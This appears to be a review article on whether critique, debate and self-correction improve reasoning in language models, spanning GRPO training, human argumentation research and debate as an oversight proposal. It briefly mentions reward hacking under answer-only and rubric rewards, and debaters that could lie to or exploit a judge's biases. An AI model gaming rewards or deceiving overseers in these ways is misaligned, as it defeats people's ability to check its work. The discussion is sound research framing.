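# Whether Adversarial Critique Improves Reasoning in AI Models Trained on Their Own Chains of Thought

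## Training a model on its own chains of thought, and the ways critique can be added

Adversarial critique means having a critic look for faults in a piece of reasoning and argue against it. Courts and peer review depend on it. In AI research, the critic can be a second language model, the same model in a different role, or a person. Today's strongest systems for mathematics and programming learnt to reason mostly without a critic. They write out their working, a program compares the final answer with a known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about what a critic would add, partly because "reasoning" covers both the answer and the steps that lead to it, and partly because a critic can be introduced at different points.

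### Chains of thought and the final-answer reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a hard question immediately or write out some working first, which is called its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They included eight worked examples in the prompt for PaLM 540B, a large Google model. Without further training, it reached the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

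Developers train reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training run that scored final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a box, where a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming, the developers ran the code against test cases. A second reward went to attempts that kept the reasoning inside designated tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

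In solitary training, a model learns without a critic from a final-answer reward, a score that depends only on whether its last answer is right. DeepSeek chose this reward because its researchers had found that neural networks trained to score reasoning were open to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the work doesn't improve. The reward suits a narrow range of subjects. IEEE Spectrum explained in 2025 that developers have trained reasoning models mainly on mathematics, code and logic puzzles because answers to these are easy to check. Some have since moved into other subjects by scoring answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking can still occur with this method. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before training.

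### One step of training

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier project of the company's, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second network, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and rewards the model for beating the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It samples several solutions to the same question and compares them with one another. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

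A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that solution, and a negative one lowers it. To limit how far the model changes, the full formula adds nothing extra for moving a token's probability beyond a set range in one update, and it subtracts a penalty for drift from a reference copy of the model.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, while *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, uses eight. If two of eight samples reach the right answer, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, where p is the share of correct samples. Each correct sample therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If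 one of the two correct samples used a faulty step, it still gets +1.73, because the reward depends only on the answer.

| Sample | Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | right | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | contains a faulty step | right | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 to 8 | various | wrong | 0 | −0.58 |

Samples 1 and 2 get exactly the same reinforcement. The formula has no term for individual steps, and all the tokens of a solution share one advantage, so the faulty step becomes more probable along with everything around it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, made the same point about dead ends in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Similarly, if a sound derivation has a slip in its last line, the whole solution counts as a failure.

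Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, including lucky ones. A correct sample gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one right out of eight, but +1 if four are right. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) drops the division for this reason and subtracts only the mean. If all eight samples are right, or all eight wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from them. *StructReward* leaves such groups out.

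*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of sample 2. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find it on a balance in as few weighings as possible. The solution began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The pans would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that followed had no support. The boxed answer of two weighings was still correct.

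Ye and colleagues write the expected reward as roughly α + ε(1 − α), where α is the probability that the reasoning is valid and ε is the probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. While ε is close to zero, the reward can rise much only if α rises, so training favors valid reasoning. But training can also raise ε. If α stays at 0.6 while ε climbs from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected reward rises from 0.64 to 0.72, even though the share of valid solutions has not changed. How much ε rises in practice depends on how easy the answers are to guess.

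### Who does the criticising, and where

Four roles recur in this research. A generator produces a solution. A critic looks for faults in the solution and describes them. A verifier scores it as right or wrong, with or without giving reasons. A judge decides after reading the solution and any arguments about it. In the coin problem, a program that checks the solution against the answer key is a verifier, and it would mark the solution correct. A critic would say that the first weighing cannot balance, and the judge would have to decide whether the critic is right. One model can fill several roles in turn, and a person can be the critic or judge.

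Critique can be added while a model is answering a question. The generator reads the objections and revises its answer, but its weights don't change, so any improvement doesn't carry over to the next question. Researchers call this self-correction when the model reviews its own answer without outside information, and multi-agent debate when several copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own.

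In training, by contrast, the critic's findings change the reward and therefore the model. Suppose a critic catches the faulty step in sample 2 and the developers cut that sample's reward to 0. The group mean falls to 0.125 and the deviation to 0.331. The sound solution now gets +2.65, and the faulty one drops from +1.73 to −0.38. If the critic had mistakenly objected to sample 1 instead, the model would have learned to prefer the faulty solution, so the critic's accuracy matters much more in training than in a single conversation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a proof generator against a verifier in this way. Debate training goes further by having models argue opposite sides and rewarding them according to a judge's verdict.

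The remaining use of critique is to help a person decide whether to accept an answer, which can work even if the generator doesn't improve. A reviewer who would have missed the problem with the scales makes a better decision about the same solution if a critic helps them spot it. Evidence from one of these settings can't be assumed to apply to another. For example, a model may be unable to use criticism in conversation and still learn from it over thousands of training updates.

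### When checking is easier than solving

A critic is useful only if it can find faults that the generator could not avoid. Researchers usually hope it can because checking tends to be easier than producing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many trials but confirming that a full grid obeys the rules is trivial. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that generation has to search a vast space of possibilities and evaluation does not. Other tasks are harder to check than to produce. Wei's example is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence, though it would take years to establish whether it benefits people. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key, for example, makes it easy to check the answer to a competition problem, but not the reasoning behind it.

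The amount by which a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them is its generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement. Sample many solutions from a generator f, let a verifier g reweight or filter them, and compare quality before and after:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f),

where J is average quality, for instance the share of correct answers. Say a model is right in 40% of its attempts, and on review it passes 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the solutions that survive, 57% are right, and the gap is 17 points. A reviewer that passes 80% of everything leaves the share at 40%, for a gap of zero, however fluent its comments.

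Song and colleagues drew 128 solutions per problem from base models of several families and had each model review its own. The smallest models, including Llama-2 7B, solved a fair number of problems but showed no positive gap under almost every method of checking. When one model checked another's work, the gap grew with the strength of the checker and shrank as the generator got stronger. Those models are now old, and larger ones did show gaps, but capable systems can lack a gap too. Shao and colleagues found none in written mathematical proofs until they trained for it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites documented cases in which models generate answers better than they check them. Whether a gap exists should therefore be measured for each task and each pair of models.

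### What a fair comparison needs

Critique requires generating more text, which often improves answers by itself. A debate among three models over three rounds generates nine responses. If the debate does better than a single response, the improvement may come from the argument or only from the extra attempts.

One simple way to use nine attempts without any critique is to sample nine answers independently and take the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this majority vote, which raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The gain is partly a matter of probability. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and always makes the same error otherwise, a vote of nine is right about 73% of the time. Wrong answers usually differ from one another,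 which helps the vote further. If the model is right only 40% of the time and its errors do agree, the same vote is right just 27% of the time. A critic could in principle do better on such questions, because a good argument could let a correct minority answer win.

A test at matched compute therefore has both methods generate the same amount of text. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports such a test with 23 small open-weight models. Averaged over four tasks, a single answer scored 80.4%, a debate of three agents over three rounds 84.4%, and a vote over nine samples 84.8%. Debate thus scored four points higher than a single answer but showed no gain over the vote. Even this comparison favors debate somewhat, because the debaters also read one another's text. Counting that reading, they processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote did.

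*PACE* (2026) lists several more comparisons at matched budgets, most with similar results. One exception is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), which reports a best score of 70.0% for debate and 68.7% for majority vote at comparable compute. The 1.3-point margin is small, but it shows that majority vote does not necessarily win.

### Three meanings of "improves reasoning"

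The accuracy figures above all measure improvement by the number of correct answers. This is the most common and easiest way to measure it, and for many purposes it is the measure that matters.

A model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. In 2,000 samples from a small mathematics model, Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses, with Anthropic's Claude as the judge. Stronger models do better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. They counted any false claim as an error, whether or not the result depended on it, so these 24 answers were not necessarily lucky guesses. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of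 the chains of thought with at least one step unfaithful to the documents still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model relied on memorized facts that happened to be true, and sometimes it noticed the problem later and corrected it.

Sound written steps also don't guarantee that the model reached its answer that way. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that writing a chain of thought improves results but warns that the text may not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer. A critic that reads only the text can improve the text, but it may or may not improve the computation.

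Another measure is the number of wrong answers that users accept. If a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a critic's objections lead the user to discard 20 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, the user keeps 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The share of errors among accepted answers falls from 30% to 13%, but the user loses 5 correct answers, a trade-off that could be excellent for a hospital but poor for a student.

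Measurements can easily conflate these meanings. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to flag physics solutions containing an error, with and without the correct answer in view. Seeing the answer raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of correct solutions passed, from 0.637 to 0.796. The models caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but showed no sign of improvement on solutions where a right answer hid an error. The researchers then gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the certified one. The rate of flagging fell by 66 percentage points, although the reasoning was unchanged.

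## Why argument was expected to improve reasoning, in people and then in machines (2011 to 2018)

Before anyone tested critics on language models, psychologists had asked whether people reason better when someone argues back. Many psychologists hold a dual-process view, in which people make most judgments by fast, unconscious intuition and correct the mistaken ones by slow, deliberate reasoning. If the purpose of reasoning is to correct intuition, a careful person should be able to reason well alone.

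Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, objected that reasoning does this job poorly. It introduces mistakes of its own, and people who have already reached a conclusion by intuition tend to use reasoning to justify it rather than test it. They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating other people's arguments, a view called the argumentative theory of reasoning and later also the interactionist theory. The theory allows for other uses of reasoning. Mercier and Sperber compare it to the human foot, which people use for both running and walking but which is better shaped for walking.

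### What people gain from arguing

The theory starts with the risk that a speaker is mistaken or dishonest. Listeners learn a great deal from other people, but they would do better to stop listening if they were misled too often. People therefore filter what they hear by considering whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and by checking the message against what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance.

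This filter also blocks true messages from speakers the listener doesn't trust enough. An argument can get such a message through, because the listener can assess the reasons separately from the speaker. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he only tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning.

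Human exchange thus supplies several incentives to evaluate reasons:

- **The cost of being misled.** A listener who accepts a bad argument has to live with the resulting false belief.
- **Reputation.** Listeners adjust their trust in a speaker, and members of a group judge who is clever partly by the strength of the arguments each person offers.
- **The need to convince a sceptic.** A speaker without authority gets nowhere with a doubtful listener unless the reasons survive the listener's objections.

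Mercier uses this account to predict that people reason differently when they produce arguments than when they evaluate them. When they produce arguments, they should be biased, because reasons for the other side would not help them persuade anyone. They should also be lazy, because a speaker can't easily guess which of many possible objections a listener will raise, and waiting to answer the one that comes takes less effort. When they evaluate an opponent's argument, they should be demanding enough to reject weak reasons but objective enough to accept strong ones. Research on jurors fits this pattern. People asked to defend a view usually fail to anticipate objections to it, but when researchers showed mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all of them found arguments against that verdict.

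### A card problem, alone and in groups

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic problem from the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, although nothing on its back could break the rule.

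Only about one person in ten solves the task alone. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil compared students working alone with students who discussed the problem in small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports their success rates as 9% for individuals and 70% for groups, while Mercier and Sperber put the group figure at 80%. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences. The 2024 paper lists one in which success rose from 9% to 50% and another from 20% to 63%.

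A majority vote could not produce this result. If each person has a 9% chance of being right, a majority of five people will be right less than 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five has the right answer is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. So even if the solver always convinced the others, groups of that size would succeed far less often than Moshman and Geil's did. Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. Mercier and Sperber cite other experiments in which groups did this by combining the correct parts of their members' answers.

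In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong, which Mercier and Sperber take as evidence against the idea that the others simply copied the cleverest member. General intelligence would also have been a poor guide to whom to copy, since it correlates with success on the task at only 0.33. Greater motivation does not explain the improvement either, because people often work less hard in groups, and paying individuals for correct answers has generally failed to help.

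Argument may not be the only way to improve reasoning, however. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups did. The researchers attributed this to information pooling and feedback from the payoffs, so seeing who profits can apparently replace some of the persuasion that happens in discussion.

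### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Group experiments can't easily separate the quality of an argument from the way people treat it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) solved this by having people judge their own arguments without knowing it. The 237 participants, recruited online, answered five logic problems and justified each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from another person, and could change their minds.

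On one of the five problems, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as the other person's. They told participants who had been wrong that they had given the valid answer, and told those who had been right that they had given the most common wrong answer.

Afterwards, 53% of participants reported that they had noticed a swap. Of the 108 people in the analysis who hadn't, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of their arguments for valid ones, so they were better than chance at telling the two apart.

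These figures give a rough estimate of the generation-verification gap. Of the 108 arguments, 44 (41%) supported a valid answer. When the writers saw their own arguments again, they accepted 48, of which 26 (54%) supported a valid answer. Having people filter their own arguments therefore raised the share supporting a valid answer by 13 percentage points.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether a second look at the problem was enough to improve their answers. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change it. Writing the argument did little to improve their answers. On the problem that the researchers would later manipulate, 141 participants kept their answer and 23 changed it, and they abandoned valid answers about as often as invalid ones (13% and 17%). When the researchers presented participants' own arguments as someone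 else's, those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones.

Both experiments leave the participants who noticed the swap out of the analysis, which is a weakness because they tended to be the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raised the possibility that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Participants who rejected an invalid argument were also keeping a valid answer that the screen showed as their own, so some may have recognized the better answer without finding the flaw in the argument. The experiments show convincingly that people can correct an error they let through in their own writing when they think it is someone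 else's, but less clearly that they do it by careful criticism.

### The conditions for argument to help

People who argue do not always reason better. Mercier sorts the outcomes by how much conflict there is between opinions and how much opportunity for dialogue:

| Setting | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People collect support for what they already believe | The intuition that is easiest to justify wins |
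| Receiving an argument with no chance to discuss it | People think of objections that nobody answers, and may become surer of their own view | A strong enough argument changes their minds |
| Discussion | Arguments for the shared opinion pile up unexamined | The best-defended opinion gains influence |

Real disagreement is therefore one condition for argument to improve reasoning, since people examine an argument most carefully when they reject its conclusion. Mercier notes that participants also need a common incentive to find the truth, even if it is only that everyone is better off with accurate beliefs. Under these conditions, confirmation bias can be useful. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, describe it as a way to divide labor, in which each person searches for evidence on one side and relies on the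 others to find its flaws.

Participants must also be willing to revise their views, and a simple arithmetic problem suggests that they often are. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone answer that the ball costs 10 cents and then find reasons to support this, although the correct answer is 5 cents. In a group, one member with the right answer nearly always persuades the rest. People who were confident in the wrong answer are as likely as less confident people to change their minds when given an argument for the right one. Mercier and Sperber (2019) also report an experiment in which attributing equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments.

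Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, has since tested the theory on language models that debate one another.

### Objections to the theory

One objection is that people often reason well alone. Trouche and colleagues' participants, for instance, solved an average of 2.9 out of five problems before they saw anybody else's argument. Mercier accepts that people sometimes correct themselves, particularly when they can't find a good enough reason to keep a belief or have met counterarguments in an earlier discussion. Some critics also argue that reasoning could have evolved for argument and later become useful for private reflection. That possibility is compatible with the theory's account of how reasoning evolved, but it means the theory alone can't show that a solitary reasoner needs an opponent.

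O'Madagain (2019), in *Is Reasoning Culturally Transmitted?*, adds that people learn some of their reasoning skill from others. Someone comparing the beer in two bars may trust a first impression, while a friend who knows statistics would suggest a blind tasting and a *t*-test, which shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. It took a talented statistician to invent the test, but students now learn it routinely. Mercier and Sperber classify using such methods as problem-solving rather than reasoning. O'Madagain replies that learning why the test works changes what a person accepts as a good reason. In one experiment, three-year-olds became better at finding problems in another child's argument after adults trained them by discussing the strength of reasons.

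O'Madagain presents this as a small addition to the theory, but it bears on whether the benefits of criticism can last. In a study by the psychologists Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell, children who debated weekly for a year later wrote better argumentative essays on their own than children who were taught traditionally. Debating had apparently taught them a skill they could use without an opponent.

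Groups can also make reasoning worse. People who already agree may become more extreme when they discuss a subject, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Mercier and Sperber reply that this happens mostly in artificial settings, such as experiments and committees, where people have to debate even though they disagree about little. When members do disagree, discussion often brings them closer together. Moshman, in a later chapter on collaborative reasoning, concludes that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on factors such as their size and circumstances.

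Massolo and colleagues found a case in which discussion seems to have hurt accuracy. They asked 239 Argentinian students, about half of them in groups of three to five, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. Groups scored slightly higher overall, with 6.07 correct compared with 5.70 for individuals. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals got 61% right and groups only 50%. One such argument stated that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The premises allow every writer to be a famous woman, but the conclusion is so obviously true that a reader may not notice.

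The theory can accommodate this, since people who all believe a conclusion have no motive to attack the argument for it. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of students, because the statistical test counted each group member separately even though each group gave one agreed answer. If the effect is real, though, adding more people does not protect against an error that they all find plausible.

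### A proposal to train machines by debate

The best-known proposal to use argument in training AI addressed a different problem. Developers can train a system by demonstrating what they want or by rating what it does, but neither works when the task is too hard for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, suggested that a second system could point out flaws in the first one's answer. Those flaws might also be hard to judge, so the first system should be able to respond, and the exchange would continue until the disagreement came down to something a person could decide.

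The proposed game has two debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Reinforcement learning would reward the model for winning against a copy of itself. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

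In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked the wrong destination after any of the earlier statements, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debate doesn't have to cover every consideration, because if both debaters are strong, each chooses the most damaging reply, and the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the others they could have taken. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't judge a champion's move, but can watch another champion try to refute it and count the score at the end.

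The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. It could hold for some subjects and judges but not others, and Irving and colleagues treat it as something to test.

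### The analogy with complexity theory

To show how much a weak judge might achieve, the paper replaces the person with a program H that can do only fast computations, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a powerful helper proposes a solution x, H only has to check it, as with a completed sudoku. This gives the larger class NP, in which the answer is yes if some x makes H accept.

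A debater who replies with an objection y changes the condition to

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x that the judge accepts for question q whatever objection y the opponent makes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the winner of a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

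Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 95 for the numbers up to 500, she has to claim 75 for the rest, although there are only 73. Bob points to the false half, and Alice has to split that one in turn. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds one round. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

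Irving and colleagues stress that these results are only analogies. The results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true counts, which takes far more work than the judge does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addressed part of this problem with debates in which the honest side has a winning strategy even with limited computation.

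### A first test, and the limits of the idea

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold such a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image. One committed to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter, and the judge decided which digit fitted better. The judge identified 59.4% of images correctly from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

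OpenAI explained the result by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie. The result also depended on the liar having to choose one wrong answer in advance. When the liar could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning. The debaters had more information than the judge but were no better at reasoning, and they could not make false statements about a pixel. A search program chose their moves, so they did not learn anything. The experiment also compared debate with random pixels rather than pixels chosen by a single unopposed player, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent.

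Mercier found that human discussion works best when participants share an interest in the truth and change their minds. The proposal also departs from these conditions, because its debaters have opposed interests and one who switches answers halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected this because nobody can define honesty in advance and the two could agree on a consistent lie. Only the judge has to care about the truth and be willing to revise a belief, so the proposal depends heavily on how good the judge is.

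People may not be good enough judges. They tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater could exploit this bias, which Massolo and colleagues later measured in groups. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, or training people to judge better. Some questions are also hard to settle by following a single line of argument because they depend on many pieces of weak evidence.

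Training might fail even with an ideal judge. Once both debaters have become honest, they no longer get practice at catching lies and may forget how. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

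## Self-correction and debate between models when answering, from the gains of 2023 to the controlled tests of 2025 and 2026

Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it needs reinforcement learning, opposed debaters and a judge. When capable chat models became available, researchers tried the simpler method of prompting them, without further training, to criticize their own or one another's answers before settling on a final one. Early reports in 2023 described large gains, and researchers have since argued about where the gains came from.

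### The first debates between chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that many later studies follow:

1. Three copies of a model answer a question separately, each writing out its reasoning.
2. Each copy receives the other two answers with their reasoning. A prompt asks it to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
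3. The copies repeat the second step with the updated answers.
4. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

The copies compare answers, and one criticizes another only if it happens to notice a mistake. They have no assigned sides, and no judge rules on their arguments.

On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8% after debate. On GSM8K it rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while a single copy that reviewed its own answer fell to 75.0%. In some debates every copy began with a wrong answer and they still ended on the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have produced. Moshman and Geil saw something similar in groups of students. Du and colleagues also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 math problems. Together they solved 17, compared with 14 for ChatGPT alone and 11 for Bard alone.

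But a majority vote over the three initial answers already reached 81.0% on GSM8K, so half of the eight-point gain could be had without any discussion. The other half amounts to four questions, since the test had only 100.

### Models reviewing their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) started by asking why a model that could correct its own answer wouldn't give the correct one the first time. They prompted a model to answer, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in view. The model got no outside information about whether its first answer was right.

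| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. On the rest, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. It did worst on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The wrong options are often plausible, and a prompt to look for problems can push the model towards one of them.

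Earlier studies had found that self-correction works. Huang and colleagues disagreed, and traced the difference to the earlier studies' use of the answer key. Those studies stopped the review as soon as the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to spoil a correct answer. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but much of that gain requires no reasoning. The questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it had not tried whenever its answer was wrong would fix a quarter of its original errors in the first round and another quarter in the second, reaching 87.9%.

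Another apparent success of self-correction came from a badly written first prompt. In a constrained writing task, the feedback prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the original instructions did. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

The wording of the review prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K when asked to report any serious problems, but only half a point when asked to verify the answer and explain. All these results come from 2023 chat models, which predate reasoning models that check their work within one long chain of thought.

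Huang and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K debate on all 1,319 test problems and compared it with a majority vote over the same number of responses. After one round of debate, which takes six responses, debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. After a second round, with nine responses, debate scored 83.0%, no better than before, while the vote rose to 88.2%.

### How much of the gain is voting

Voting works because voters make different mistakes. Suppose three model instances, usually called agents in this research, each answer 70% of questions correctly and err independently. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. If the three always err together, the majority is right on 70%, the same as a single agent. If they err together on half of the questions and independently on the other half, the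 majority is right on 74.2%.

If the agents are independent, a gain of 8.4 points is possible before any of them reads another's answer. Debate can increase this gain if arguments turn wrong answers into right ones, but it can also erase the gain, because agents that read one another's answers are no longer independent.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from that of voting, using teams of five agents on seven benchmarks. They tried three debate arrangements: every agent reads all the others' responses, each reads only a few, or a central agent combines them. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% with a single answer, 73.8% with the best kind of debate and 76.9% with a vote over the five first answers. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The best debates ran for two rounds after the first answers, so they generated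 15 responses, three times as many as the vote used.

Qwen's deficit comes entirely from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and a debate in which every model reads every other model's responses scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. Without that benchmark, two rounds of this debate average 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote stays ahead by more than two points even without arithmetic. At best, then, debate matched the vote while using three times as much compute.

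Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of how an agent responds to other agents' answers. The agent's belief consists of a weight for each possible answer, and it gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. In each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every response that gave that answer, including the agent's own.

Take an agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads five responses, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average three are right and two wrong, which makes the weights 9 and 6, and the belief is still 9/15 = 60%. If all five happen to be right, the belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. The gains and losses cancel, and in general

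E[p_t | previous round] = p_(t−1),

where p_t is the agent's belief in the right answer after round t. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The equation holds whenever the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief as the agent itself, as identical copies do at the start.

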